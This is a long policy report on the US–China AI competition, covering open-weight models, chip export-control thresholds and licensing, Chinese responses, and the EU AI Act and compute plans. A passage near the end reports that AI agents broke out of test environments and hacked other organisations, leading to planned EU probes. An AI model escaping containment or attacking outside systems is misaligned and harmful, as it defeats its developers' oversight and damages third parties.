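Chinese companies started releasing open-weight models on their own, though the releases can look like a government strategy to win influence abroad. Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, attributes the releases to commercial competition in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Alibaba published its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its technology. Alibaba's managers still argue about whether giving models away costs too much revenue.

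The state has since made openness official policy. In AI Plus, the State Council asks for open-source projects with international influence and encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to them. It also describes AI as an "international public good" and promises to help countries of the Global South build their own abilities. Open-weight models suit this promise because any country can run them itself. By Graylin's count, people have downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 new models from them.

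If commercial motives led to China's open-model policy, they could also end it. A company that depends on selling access to its best model has good reason to stop publishing it, and the State Council's incentives are small compared with that revenue. The government could order companies to keep their models open, but it would then have to persuade them to keep spending heavily on products they give away.

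American interest in open models is the clearest case of one country copying the other. The action plan, published six months after DeepSeek's R1, called for "leading open models founded on American values" and argued that such models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world might standardise on them. American companies have responded cautiously. Brookings notes that Google and OpenAI have published scaled-down models while keeping their best ones closed.

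The federal government has done little to change that. The action plan lets developers decide whether to release their models openly and offers indirect help, mainly cheaper computing power for start-ups and academics. A public programme has given more than 600 research teams access to computing, data and models, but the Wilson Center found no sign of the government-backed market in computing power that officials had proposed. American companies are also divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers open models inherently unsafe, while Nvidia leads an alliance that supports them. Both positions match the companies' business interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips that run any kind of model.

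### More state in Washington, bigger models in Beijing

The American government has also become more involved in the industry, an approach people usually associate with China. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The action plan recommended that similar companies promise the military priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Two federal finance agencies are preparing to support AI exports with loans and insurance.

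Officials also check what models say about politics. The action plan directs agencies to buy only models free from "top-down ideological bias", and directs CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The American standard applies only to models the government buys, so it is far narrower than a review that every public model must pass.

Some of this looks more like a return to Cold War habits than an imitation of China. The United States paid for much of its early computer industry through military contracts. The pre-release reviews seem to be a response to what American models could do. The main difference between the two countries is that Chinese officials can order a company to change course, while American officials mostly have to offer contracts, land or access, or ask companies to sign agreements.

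Beijing has moved towards the American approach by taking more interest in frontier AI, though its strategy is still mostly about using the technology. The State Council now supports breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which companies need mainly for training very large models. The manufacturing ministries want new laboratories for world models, AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves. According to Trivium China, a research firm, the five-year plan's promise to "explore" paths to AGI is the first explicit mention of AGI in a major national policy document. The firm interprets the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing doubts that ever-larger models are the only route.

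### What would have happened anyway?

Both governments cite the rivalry to justify policies they had other reasons to adopt. The table gives a rough judgement of how much the rivalry influenced the main ones.

| Policy | Would it exist without the rivalry? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| American deregulation | Probably | Trump cut rules across the whole government, not only for AI |
| American data-centre building | Mostly | Companies build for their customers, though officials also cite China's fast-growing grid |
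| Support for AI exports | In a weaker form | Companies would sell abroad anyway, but the state helps in order to keep Chinese technology out |
| American support for open models | Probably not | It followed DeepSeek's success |
| AI Plus and factory programmes | Probably | They address productivity and an ageing workforce |
| Chinese self-reliance in chips | In a weaker form | The ambition is old, but American restrictions made it urgent |
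| Chinese rules on AI services | Yes | They serve control at home and may slow companies down |

The action plan itself contains good evidence that deregulation had motives besides competition with China. Officials based the cuts on a January 2025 order that covered all federal rules. They also wanted to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk, a change unrelated to China. The competition made these policies easier to defend, because supporters could accuse opponents of helping Beijing.

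The race's effect on Chinese policy is harder to isolate. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats AI Plus as a continuation of the 2017 national plan, which came before the American chip controls. China would therefore have promoted AI without those controls. But the 2017 plan already described AI as a focus of international competition, so it is less certain that China would have promoted AI on this scale without any rival.

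Experts agree more about China's push for self-reliance. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a discussion of the first five-year plan since the chip controls, notes that China's high-tech ambitions go back decades. Caixin's *Tech Self-Reliance, AI Take Spotlight in China's Five-Year Plan* (2025) reports that the push intensified after the United States began to restrict Chinese access to chips, chip-making equipment and machine tools in 2018. American policy probably did not create the goal, but it convinced Chinese leaders to spend much more on it.

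### Has Washington misdiagnosed the contest?

Graylin thinks American strategy wrongly assumes a single finish line at AGI. In his version of the stag hunt, the United States is in the worst position because it hunts the stag (superintelligence) alone while China collects hares (useful AI in factories, hospitals and developing countries). He would rather both countries concentrate on practical uses first and pursue superintelligence together once they know more about managing the risks. He would also limit export controls to technology with real military uses or uses in weapons of mass destruction.

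The comparison does not fit the American companies very well. A hunter who fails to catch a stag goes home with nothing, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models they build along the way. Graylin also puts the Chinese lag at two to three months, shorter than most testers estimated during 2026. He writes that neither country's July 2025 plan mentions the other, although one heading in the American plan is about countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Concern about slow adoption is also as strong in the American plan as it is in Graylin's own writing.

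Graylin is more convincing about the armed forces. It can take more than a year to certify a model for secret military work, and he cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old Claude model for operations against Iran. If those reports are right, a six-month lead at the frontier had no military value in that case, because the planners were using a much older model. The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies may shorten the delay, but signing them does not by itself speed up certification.

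### The cost of the data-centre boom

Other critics worry more about the cost of the American strategy than its direction. Kyle Chan of Brookings cites a projection that American spending on AI computing infrastructure will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. Spending on that scale could raise energy prices, draw money away from other parts of the economy, and hide problems such as rising unemployment by keeping overall growth high. Chan calls this spending a giant, risky bet on AGI and questions whether the United States is running the right race.

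The administration has responded to complaints about electricity bills mainly with another voluntary pledge. On 4 March 2026 seven large technology companies promised to pay for the power plants and grid connections their data centres need, so that households would not have to. In July the administration extended the scheme to utilities, state officials and data-centre developers, but kept it voluntary. The pledge can help with bills, but not with Chan's larger worry. Because private companies pay for nearly everything in the action plan, the government has few ways to restrain them if they spend too much.

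China's planners are taking a different risk, because their strategy depends on AI being useful almost everywhere. Beijing expects AI to solve all kinds of domestic problems, but Arcesati warns that adopting it so widely does not guarantee success. Gruzer suggests it could worsen unemployment. Robots may fill jobs that an ageing workforce leaves empty, but AI could also replace many workers before new kinds of work appear, and youth unemployment in China is already high.

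## Do US chip export controls slow China down?

American chip controls have probably slowed China's AI developers, though more likely by months than by years. They limit how much computing power Chinese companies can buy. They also push those companies towards Chinese-made chips, and they have provoked Beijing into restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. The size of the effect is uncertain because Washington keeps changing the rules and Beijing has turned away some chips that Washington was willing to let China buy.

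### Which chips the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, identifies advanced chips by their performance, so a company cannot escape the rules by renaming a product. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula includes bit length because multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes more work than multiplying two 8-bit ones.

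Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a unit of computing power, has a TPP of about 16,000. Without sparsity, a technique that doubles the chip's speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation, it does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824. Eight-bit numbers give almost the same TPP because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Nvidia lists the 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion, which assumes sparsity, but BIS counts only the speed without it.

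A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest control, and the H100 has more than three times that. Weaker chips can also fall under the rules if they pack a lot of performance into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise link many small chips to replace a large one. BIS divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres and calls the result performance density. These are the limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

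| TPP | Performance density | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Strict |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Strict |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Lighter |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Lighter |

A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,000 is strictly controlled if it is smaller than about 338 square millimetres, and uncontrolled if it is larger than 625 square millimetres. Chips for gaming computers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

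The rules also cover high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. They cover chipmaking machines too, because a ban on chips alone would have sent Chinese buyers to Chinese factories. The hardest machines to replace are the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) printers made by the Dutch company ASML, which draw the finest patterns on silicon. Since January 2025, chip factories outside China have also had to presume that an advanced chip is under strict control unless an approved designer vouches for it or they can show that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with the H100's 80 billion.

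### How officials decide on a licence

An exporter sends BIS a purchase order and the total TPP of the shipment, and BIS reviews the application with other agencies. The decision depends most on the standard they start from. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the exporter gives them an unusually good reason to approve the sale. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale on its merits.

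The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one class of chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order and that shipments to China will stay below half of what it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample of the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who will use them remotely. Stronger chips still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

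By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell to companies with Chinese ties, according to House committee records released in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). It had refused or held back the rest, about three-quarters of the total. Tencent, Baidu and the car maker BYD got everything they asked for, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it requested, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

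Critics doubt how carefully BIS chose the buyers it approved. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people. The New York Times found that the registered address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, was an empty office, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). BIS replied that applicants must meet significant extra security requirements.

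### Four years of reversals

The first rules, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, chip-making equipment and supercomputers in China. Officials gave a military reason, writing in the Federal Register (2023) that China wanted these chips for AI models that would help it surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies.

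The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which were legal when Nvidia sold them. In October 2023 BIS replaced the old criteria with simpler ones based on TPP and density, which covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP is just below the 2,400 threshold. BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

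In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export the best chips almost anywhere, and it applied export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and has not replaced it, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

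In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, and Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of sales in one quarter. In July the administration let sales resume. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips at the time. Kessler argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

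Beijing was much less keen on the H200 than Washington expected. In January 2026, Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). By May, the United States had cleared ten Chinese buyers, but the buyers held back after guidance from the Chinese government. One Chinese concern was that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities because they pass through US territory on the way, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

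The first H200s arrived in August, under import licences that Beijing grants case by case. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that each large buyer had to keep most of the H200s that the US allowed it to buy outside the mainland. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, from all its licensed data-centre chips of the H200's generation. Reuters reported that another 600,000 or so H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). These two figures are hard to reconcile, because even if the whole $2.4 billion had been for the chips in Hong Kong, it would amount to only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price. Either Nvidia had not yet been paid for most of them or the count is too high.

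### The position in December 2026

Hardly any advanced American chips now enter China legally, although the January rule that allows H200 sales is still in force. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without explaining why. At the time, the company faced a scandal over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that the US Justice Department is investigating over diverted chips. On 16 November BIS had restricted the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers the current limits sufficient.

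Congress does not. On 3 December the last of the committee leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, describes them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months.
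- The Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making tools by companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, after a period of negotiation with their governments.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips abroad.

None of these proposals is law yet. As described, the Overwatch ban would leave the H200 under the existing case-by-case review, so Nvidia could start selling it again if a future administration approved.

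### How much computing power have the controls withheld?

The licence applications give a rough idea of how much demand the controls hold back. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, and IFP estimates that China has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s this year. If all 3.4 million H200s in the applications had reached China, its computing power would have grown by about three-quarters. On IFP's assumptions about how capability rises with compute, each doubling of compute cuts China's lag by about three and a quarter months, so those chips would have cut it by about two and a half months. The 880,000 that BIS approved would have cut it by less than one month.

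This estimate is crude. Buyers who expect a refusal may ask for more chips than they need, and some of these chips may already be in IFP's total. It also covers only one class of chip. Without any controls, Chinese companies would presumably have bought Blackwells too, so the total effect of the rules since 2022 is probably larger. But Beijing would have kept out some of the H200s even if BIS had approved them all, and Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall by smuggling and renting chips.

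Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, and plans to make about 750,000 of its newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Even if each one matched an H100, which is generous, they would add only about a sixth to IFP's total. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them without EUV machines and gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than Taiwan's TSMC. Demand exceeds supply, and the price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%.

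Memory may be an even tighter limit. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei has not named the source of the memory in its own chips. In September CNews, a Russian technology site, reported that Chinese makers had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% within two months as memory became more expensive. Memory prices have risen for everyone, so the controls cannot explain the whole increase, but a country with its own supply would be less affected.

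The controls on machines and memory look more effective than the controls on finished chips. Smugglers can hide chips in a shipment of ordinary servers, but an EUV machine is the size of a bus and needs constant service from the company that made it. The machine and memory controls may become less effective, since SMIC aims to increase its output of advanced wafers fivefold in two years, but more capacity would not by itself raise the low share of its chips that work.

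### Doing more with less

A common objection is that the controls push Chinese engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. A January 2025 Brookings article, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), argued that they "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress for this reason. The main example was DeepSeek's R1. But DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, American chips only slightly weaker than Nvidia's best at the time, so its success shows very little about what the team could do without American hardware.

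The most systematic evidence comes from Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They studied activity on GitHub, the website where programmers share code, in the weeks before and after four American decisions: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They counted how often people "forked" a project, meaning they copied it to their own account to use or change it. They compared projects related to large language models with other projects, and activity in China with activity in the United States.

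After the decisions, forks (copies) of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group, or about one extra copy a week for every seven projects, and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to computing power. Jin and colleagues also classified AI papers by topic and found that, after the 2022 controls, China gained on the United States in work on compressing models, running them efficiently and training them with less memory. They conclude that containment is associated with a more open and possibly more resilient Chinese AI industry.

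Jin and colleagues have a weak way of identifying which users are in China. GitHub does not reveal where most users live, so they relied on the time of day, counting all activity up to hour 17 as Chinese and the rest as American. If the hours are in Universal Time, as GitHub's records are, the Chinese group includes nearly all of the European working day and the whole morning in New York. This could hide a real difference between the two countries or make a change in Europe look like one in China.

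The timing is another problem, because DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, within the five weeks after the last of the four decisions, and a popular new model leads people to copy code regardless of US policy. The paper counts are uncertain too, because Jin and colleagues compare numbers of papers rather than shares. Chinese AI research has grown quickly on every topic, so papers on efficiency would have multiplied even if researchers' priorities had stayed the same.

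The study still supports the modest conclusion that Chinese developers became more interested in AI they could run and modify themselves at about the time American supply became unreliable. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese policy had favoured open source since at least 2015, well before the controls. They do not measure whether the controls made Chinese models better or worse, so their work cannot show whether the controls slowed China down. Any shift towards open models would still matter if the rest of the world adopted them.

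### The case for keeping the controls

Supporters can concede most of this, because they need the controls only to slow China's AI development and limit its scale, not to stop it. A lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, even if it can train one excellent model. The effect also grows without any new rule. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) documents rapid improvement in Nvidia's chips. Because the export thresholds stay fixed, each new generation widens the gap between what American and Chinese labs can legally buy.

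The delay matters most if AI soon starts to improve itself. It matters less in a long commercial competition, in which China has years to build its own chip supply. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) also points out that the controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a lab from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained.

### The case against

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the United States should not concede the Chinese market. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the hawks, because a protected home market could help Huawei grow and refine its chips. There are already signs of this. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips and gave Huawei early access that it denied to Nvidia and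 AMD. Software was one of Nvidia's main advantages in China, and every model that runs well on Huawei's chips weakens that advantage.

But Beijing protects Huawei's market too, by limiting imports of the H200. Huawei already sells all the chips it can get, so for now more demand would raise its prices more than its output. The argument is stronger over five or ten years, because current profits pay for future factories. Those factories depend on the machines that the controls also restrict, so it is consistent to want to sell China more chips and fewer machines.

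The lost revenue has been a smaller problem than Nvidia warned. Sales to China made up about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October, and other customers want more chips than it can make. A 2024 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no harm to innovation at thirty firms affected by the controls. Makers of chipmaking equipment have more to lose. ASML, a Dutch company, expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so it would bear much of the cost of stricter American rules.

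China's most effective response has been to restrict mineral exports. On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS tightened its controls on memory and chip-making tools, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors, night-vision equipment and ammunition. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, give China more leverage, since it refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes most of the magnets that electric motors and guided weapons need. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some car makers had to pause production because they lacked magnets.

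The disputes over chips and rare earths then merged. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the resumption of Nvidia's H20 chip sales to China to the talks on rare earths. In late September the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies that are at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. Ten days later Beijing announced much broader rare-earth controls, which would have applied even to foreign products containing traces of Chinese material. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, both governments suspended their new rules.

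Chinese retaliation has already led Washington to give up one of its controls, and the risk of more is the most serious objection to adding new ones. It is a weaker objection to the existing controls, because China had lived with them for years before it used rare earths as leverage, and it seems to treat them as part of a wider bargain over trade. China's ability to threaten retaliation also depends on how fast other countries open their own mines and refineries, which takes years.

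### What would settle it

The most useful missing figure is the number of advanced chips each Chinese lab can use. Licences record approvals, not deliveries, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the controls alone do not let anyone check where a chip ends up, who rents it or whether it has passed through a third country. SMIC's figures on working chips per wafer and Huawei's on its memory suppliers would show how soon China could replace American chips, but neither company has much reason to publish them.

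A record of plans that Chinese labs could not carry out would be even better evidence. If a lab postponed a large training run because it lacked chips, the controls slowed it down, regardless of how its next model scored.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, a period that began after the first controls. This lag is easier to measure than to interpret, because no one can observe how large it would have been without the controls. Sceptics can argue that three years of restrictions failed to widen the gap, while supporters can reply that China would otherwise have closed it.

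The coming year will provide a partial test, since Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China and Washington is restricting China's access to rented computing power, which IFP estimates is a quarter of the country's total compute. On IFP's assumptions, losing all of that quarter would add only about six weeks to China's lag, too little to show up reliably on Epoch AI's index. A much larger increase would suggest that compute matters more than IFP assumes, unless the American campaign against distillation caused it.

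## Is the race spreading to Europe and the rest of the world?

The competition to build the strongest models has barely spread beyond the United States and China, but most large economies now compete to use AI and to host the data centres that run it. The European Union has largely shifted from competing to build the strongest models to competing on use and hosting, and it also writes rules that American and Chinese developers must follow to sell in Europe. Outside China, nearly every country depends on American-designed chips, but many run Chinese models on them, so the world has not split into two separate technology systems.

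### Europe steps back from the frontier

Europe could compete with the US and China, be a market they fight over, or write rules for both. In 2025 its leaders still wanted to compete. The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training frontier models, and described European AI as "essential to Europe's future independence". In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the European Parliament that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" and that Europe could still draw the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift.

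Von der Leyen wants AI used in factories, hospitals, farming and energy grids. This is similar to China's AI Plus plan, but China also has companies near the frontier, and its government has set targets and created a large fund. Von der Leyen gave no figures for computing power or start-ups, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).

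The new position makes sense for factories, since a six-month-old model can still inspect welds, but it is weaker for security. In the same speech, von der Leyen warned that adversaries will soon have models capable of hacking on a scale nobody thought possible. Defenders need models of similar strength, and Washington has already cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models once, in June. She also said that Europe needs some AI capabilities of its own to protect national security, but a country cannot easily build those for its spies and soldiers alone.

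Europe's main attempt to compete at the frontier of AI is Mistral, which former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023. Its best models have trailed both American and Chinese ones. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in a funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. That valuation is high by European standards, but it equals only about a twentieth of what private investors put into American AI companies that year.

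Mistral therefore competes by publishing the weights of many of its models rather than by offering the best one. Banks and ministries can run these models themselves and keep their data in-house, though they still use Nvidia chips. This makes Mistral a serious competitor in the market for using AI and gives European governments a supplier they can turn to if an American one fails them.

### Rules that apply to foreign firms

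The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under *Article 2*, it also applies when only the system's output is used there. For example, an Ohio company that uses AI on servers in Ohio to screen job applications for a German employer is covered, because the employer uses the output in Germany.

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. They also have to keep technical documents and give information to companies that build on the model, but some open-source models are exempt from parts of this if they do not pose "systemic risk". Developers of models that do pose such a risk also have to run safety tests, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights does not exempt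 them, as the Arabic news site Arab48 explains, so the strictest rules can also apply to Chinese open-weight models.

The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk may not cover leading Chinese models. The Act as adopted presumes systemic risk when a model took more than 10^25 operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4 × 10^24, less than half the threshold, although it scored nearly as well as Grok 4. The threshold therefore favors companies that have had to learn to train with less compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it then has to make the case itself.

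The EU changed the timetable in 2026 through a law known as the AI Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed the previous November. These are the main dates, from Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026):

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
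| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers; duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing (originally August 2026) |
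| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as toys and medical devices (originally August 2027) |

Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up enforcement authorities. The delay mostly helps companies that sell or use AI for particular jobs, such as banks and makers of medical equipment. The EU kept to its schedule for the rules on frontier developers, the part of the law that matters most to the US-China race.

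The EU also began using its investigatory powers under the AI Act in late August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Chinese companies were among the recipients, Arab48 reports, though the Commission has not named them.

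The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The companies' AI agents broke out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during internal testing, which makes the case harder. Officials could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of that testing, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches that far, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

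This case will be a better test of Europe as a rule-maker than the text of the law. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a large fine could bring retaliation. The Commission also has trouble checking what developers tell it. In an open letter, researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament point out that the strictest duties rest on what developers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

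Other countries have borrowed parts of the European approach to regulating AI, but with much weaker penalties. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, and its largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Japan's 2025 law contains no fines. A developer that can satisfy EU rules will have little trouble in South Korea or Japan, which gives the EU some influence over how companies design their procedures.

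### Did strict rules cost Europe its place?

Many European companies think the Act is holding them back. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Mistral and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The lawyer Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act over-regulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus mostly cosmetic because Brussels postponed the requirements without changing most of them.

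The argument is somewhat persuasive. A start-up with 30 employees needs nearly the same documents as a company with 30,000, so the fixed cost of preparing them is a heavier burden for the start-up. Uncertainty about a law also does harm before it applies, because investors avoid products that may turn out to be illegal.

The dates, though, count against the AI Act as an explanation for Europe's absence from the frontier. Europe was already far behind when the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission could not fine anyone until a year later. American developers must follow the same rules in the EU market, so the Act does not favour them there. Several rich countries with much lighter rules, among them Britain, Japan and Canada, also have no independent company at the frontier. Britain's strongest candidate was DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, years before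 the EU proposed an AI law.

That sale suggests that capital mattered more, as critics of the regulation argument maintain. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wrote in a 2024 report to the Commission that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters a great deal for data centres. Close to 30% of the start-ups founded in Europe that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. A company serving all of Europe also deals with 27 national markets. Draghi blamed regulation too, criticising overlapping technology laws.

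The argument that regulation holds Europe back is stronger for adopting AI, the contest Europe has now chosen. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover AI in hospitals, workplaces and machines, where von der Leyen wants to see more of it. European lawmakers seem to have noticed this problem, since the Omnibus exempts machinery from the direct application of the Act and lets the Commission set separate safety requirements for it, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. If European factories still adopt AI slowly after this change, energy prices and fragmented markets will be more plausible explanations than the AI Act.

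### Chips, data centres and the cloud

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a package to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The EU makes less than 10% of the world's chips and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). A revised Chips Act would support chip design, speed up permits for factories and prepare for shortages. These measures are unlikely to produce a European rival to Nvidia's chips this decade, because a new factory takes years to build and the EU has no large company that designs such chips.

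The plans for computing power are more concrete. The EU already has a network of "AI factories", publicly funded supercomputing centres that give researchers and start-ups access to chips. The gigafactories would be several times larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. On 30 July the Commission opened a call meant to raise €20 billion for them from public and private sources. That is about 3% of what Goldman Sachs expects five American companies to invest in 2026 alone.

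The original plan was for up to five gigafactories. If each of their chips did the work of three Nvidia H100s, all five together would have about a third of the computing power that the Institute for Progress estimates China has this year. One company with all of that computing power could train a strong model, but European governments would want to share it among countries. Digital Magazin's *Cloud* (2026) notes that the gigafactories also fit awkwardly with von der Leyen's new priorities, because the Commission designed them for frontier models and now wants industrial applications.

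A second proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. It also addresses who controls the data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the EU's cloud market, and European providers hold 13%. According to a University of Cologne legal opinion, American law can require American companies to hand over data even when it is stored in Europe.

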